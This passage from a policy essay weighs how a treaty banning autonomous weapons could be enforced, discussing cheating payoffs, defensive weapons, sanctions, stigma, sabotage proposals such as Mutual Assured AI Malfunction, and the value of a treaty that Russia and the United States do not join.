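Reliance may also change the payoffs. In *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a short comment on Morrow's book, Posner notes that a state may break a rule if it gains from doing so even when the enemy breaks it too. For such a state, *P* is higher than *R*, and no inspection system can help, because the prospect of mutual violation does not deter it. An army that is outnumbered but good at software might see autonomous weapons this way.

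It might be wrong, because a world where both sides have the weapons is also dangerous. Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that when one side has faster machines, the other feels pressure to speed up, even if the machines make bad decisions. He compares the possible result, a "flash war", to a flash crash, in which automated traders drive down a stock market before people can step in. A war would be harder to reverse than a day's trading. Governments that took this danger seriously would put a lower value on *P* and have more reason to keep a ban, but it's difficult to persuade an army of this before anything has gone wrong.

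### Making cheating less attractive

Fujimoto and Benz describe two ways to deter an attacker, and both also work on a state that is considering cheating. One is to convince it that the violation won't achieve much. The other is to make the consequences too painful.

A treaty could reduce the gain from cheating by leaving states free to build jammers, nets, guns and interceptor drones, so that a rival's secret swarm would do less damage. In the earlier table, cutting *T*, the payoff from cheating, from 5 to 4 lets restraint survive ten periods of undetected cheating instead of six. Defences also protect a state whose rival has cheated, which retaliation does not. This seems the most promising answer, partly because governments will build defences anyway. But an interceptor fast enough to stop a swarm may need to choose its own targets, and software that finds a small drone in the sky could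 be adapted to find a truck on a road. The treaty would have to define a defensive weapon narrowly, perhaps as one that attacks only uncrewed objects in flight.

States could also keep the ability to respond in kind by researching autonomous weapons without fielding them. A rival would then expect a quick response to any breach, but it might also mistake the research for preparations to cheat.

**Punishment** can begin only after cheating is detected. Sanctions, for example, make the periods after detection worse for a cheat, but they don't reduce what it gains before then. In the table, they raise the limit from six periods to eight. Other governments must be willing to bear the cost of imposing them, and Russia has already been under heavy sanctions for years, which leaves less to threaten it with. The American computer module that investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia drone suggests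 that sanctions also fail to block some goods.

Stigma takes fewer resources, and it can restrain governments that never signed a treaty. The United States stayed outside the landmine treaty, yet Abramson reports that it made no new mines, used none except in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none of the banned kind until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. This long restraint was not legally required, and it ended with a change of policy on 2 December 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the previous administration's limits on where American forces could lay mines.

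Stigma also depends on people knowing what happened. A mine injury is easy to recognise, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a pilot or a machine chose a drone's victim. Even if campaigners make it shameful to let machines choose whom to kill, they may find it hard to identify the killings where this happened.

Some officers would comply without any threat, because commanders don't want weapons that attack their own troops, ignore a recall order or start a battle nobody intended. *Reciprocity Without Retaliation*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, argues more broadly that restraint can serve a state's interests even if its enemy shows none. It cites Senator John McCain, a former prisoner of war, who wanted the United States to keep to the laws of war after the attacks of 11 September 2001 although terrorist groups did not. Such self-interest should be enough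 to enforce a ban on weapons that nobody can control, but it does nothing to stop an army from using autonomous weapons that work well, which engineers are trying to build.

**Sabotage** is the most aggressive reply. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed. A government might corrupt a rival's training run with a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre.

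Threatening sabotage makes some sense against a huge training project, which needs a few large and visible sites. It makes very little sense against drones, because an army can keep the targeting software on thousands of machines, and destroying one copy leaves the rest. Sabotage also makes mistakes harder to correct. A government that wrongly suspects another can lift sanctions later, but it can't take back an air strike. And a state that expects sabotage will hide and fortify its laboratories, so the threat may make detection harder.

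A treaty can also release its members if others cheat. Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical and bacteriological weapons on the condition that it would stop binding them if another country broke it. Such a condition gives a victim a faster remedy than six months' notice, which is far longer than a software update takes. It suits a bargain between rivals but works poorly for a humanitarian rule, because the civilians harmed by the retaliation had no part in the original breach.

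### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters of autonomous weapons rules may have to choose between a treaty that Russia and the United States reject and no treaty at all. The landmine treaty gives them their best argument for going ahead. Global Rift reports that the number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, and that even the major holdouts largely avoided using landmines for years. Governments that joined a similar treaty on autonomous weapons could refuse to buy them, stop their companies from exporting parts, and give their weapons reviewers a common standard. They would also have a clearer rule to rely on if they fought each other. If supporters wait for the major powers, those countries' armies will have more years to become dependent on the weapons.

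Chilton's reading of Morrow supports starting with the states that are willing to join. If ratification is useful because it shows what a government intends, pressing reluctant governments to sign makes every signature less informative. Blanchard would accept political declarations in place of a treaty, since they can build shared expectations that later lead to law.

Opponents can reply that such a treaty would bind only scrupulous states, and Morrow's data give them some support. Morrow added up both enemies' compliance scores on each issue, so that 2 meant both complied fully and 8 meant both ignored the rule. The average was 3.78 when both had ratified the treaty and 3.74 when neither had. When only one had, compliance was worse, at 4.23, and reciprocity was weakest. This doesn't prove that one-sided ratification makes wars worse, because a state that refuses to sign may already intend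 to break the rule, but it suggests that one side's good example seldom leads its rival to comply.

The likely membership makes the problem worse. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand could give up autonomous weapons at little risk. Poland and Finland have just left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they want mines to defend their borders with Russia, and they might treat a ban on autonomous weapons the same way. Ukraine would be unlikely to sign. The treaty could end up binding very few of the armies that were going to use the weapons, even if many states joined.

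A treaty without the major powers would probably still be worth having for its effect on trade, procurement and wars between its members, but it is unlikely to change how Russia and Ukraine fight. Its drafters could try to attract front-line states with a clause like the 1925 declarations, which would free a member to use autonomous weapons against an enemy that used them first. Poland might then feel able to join, but the ban would lapse in the war it is preparing for.
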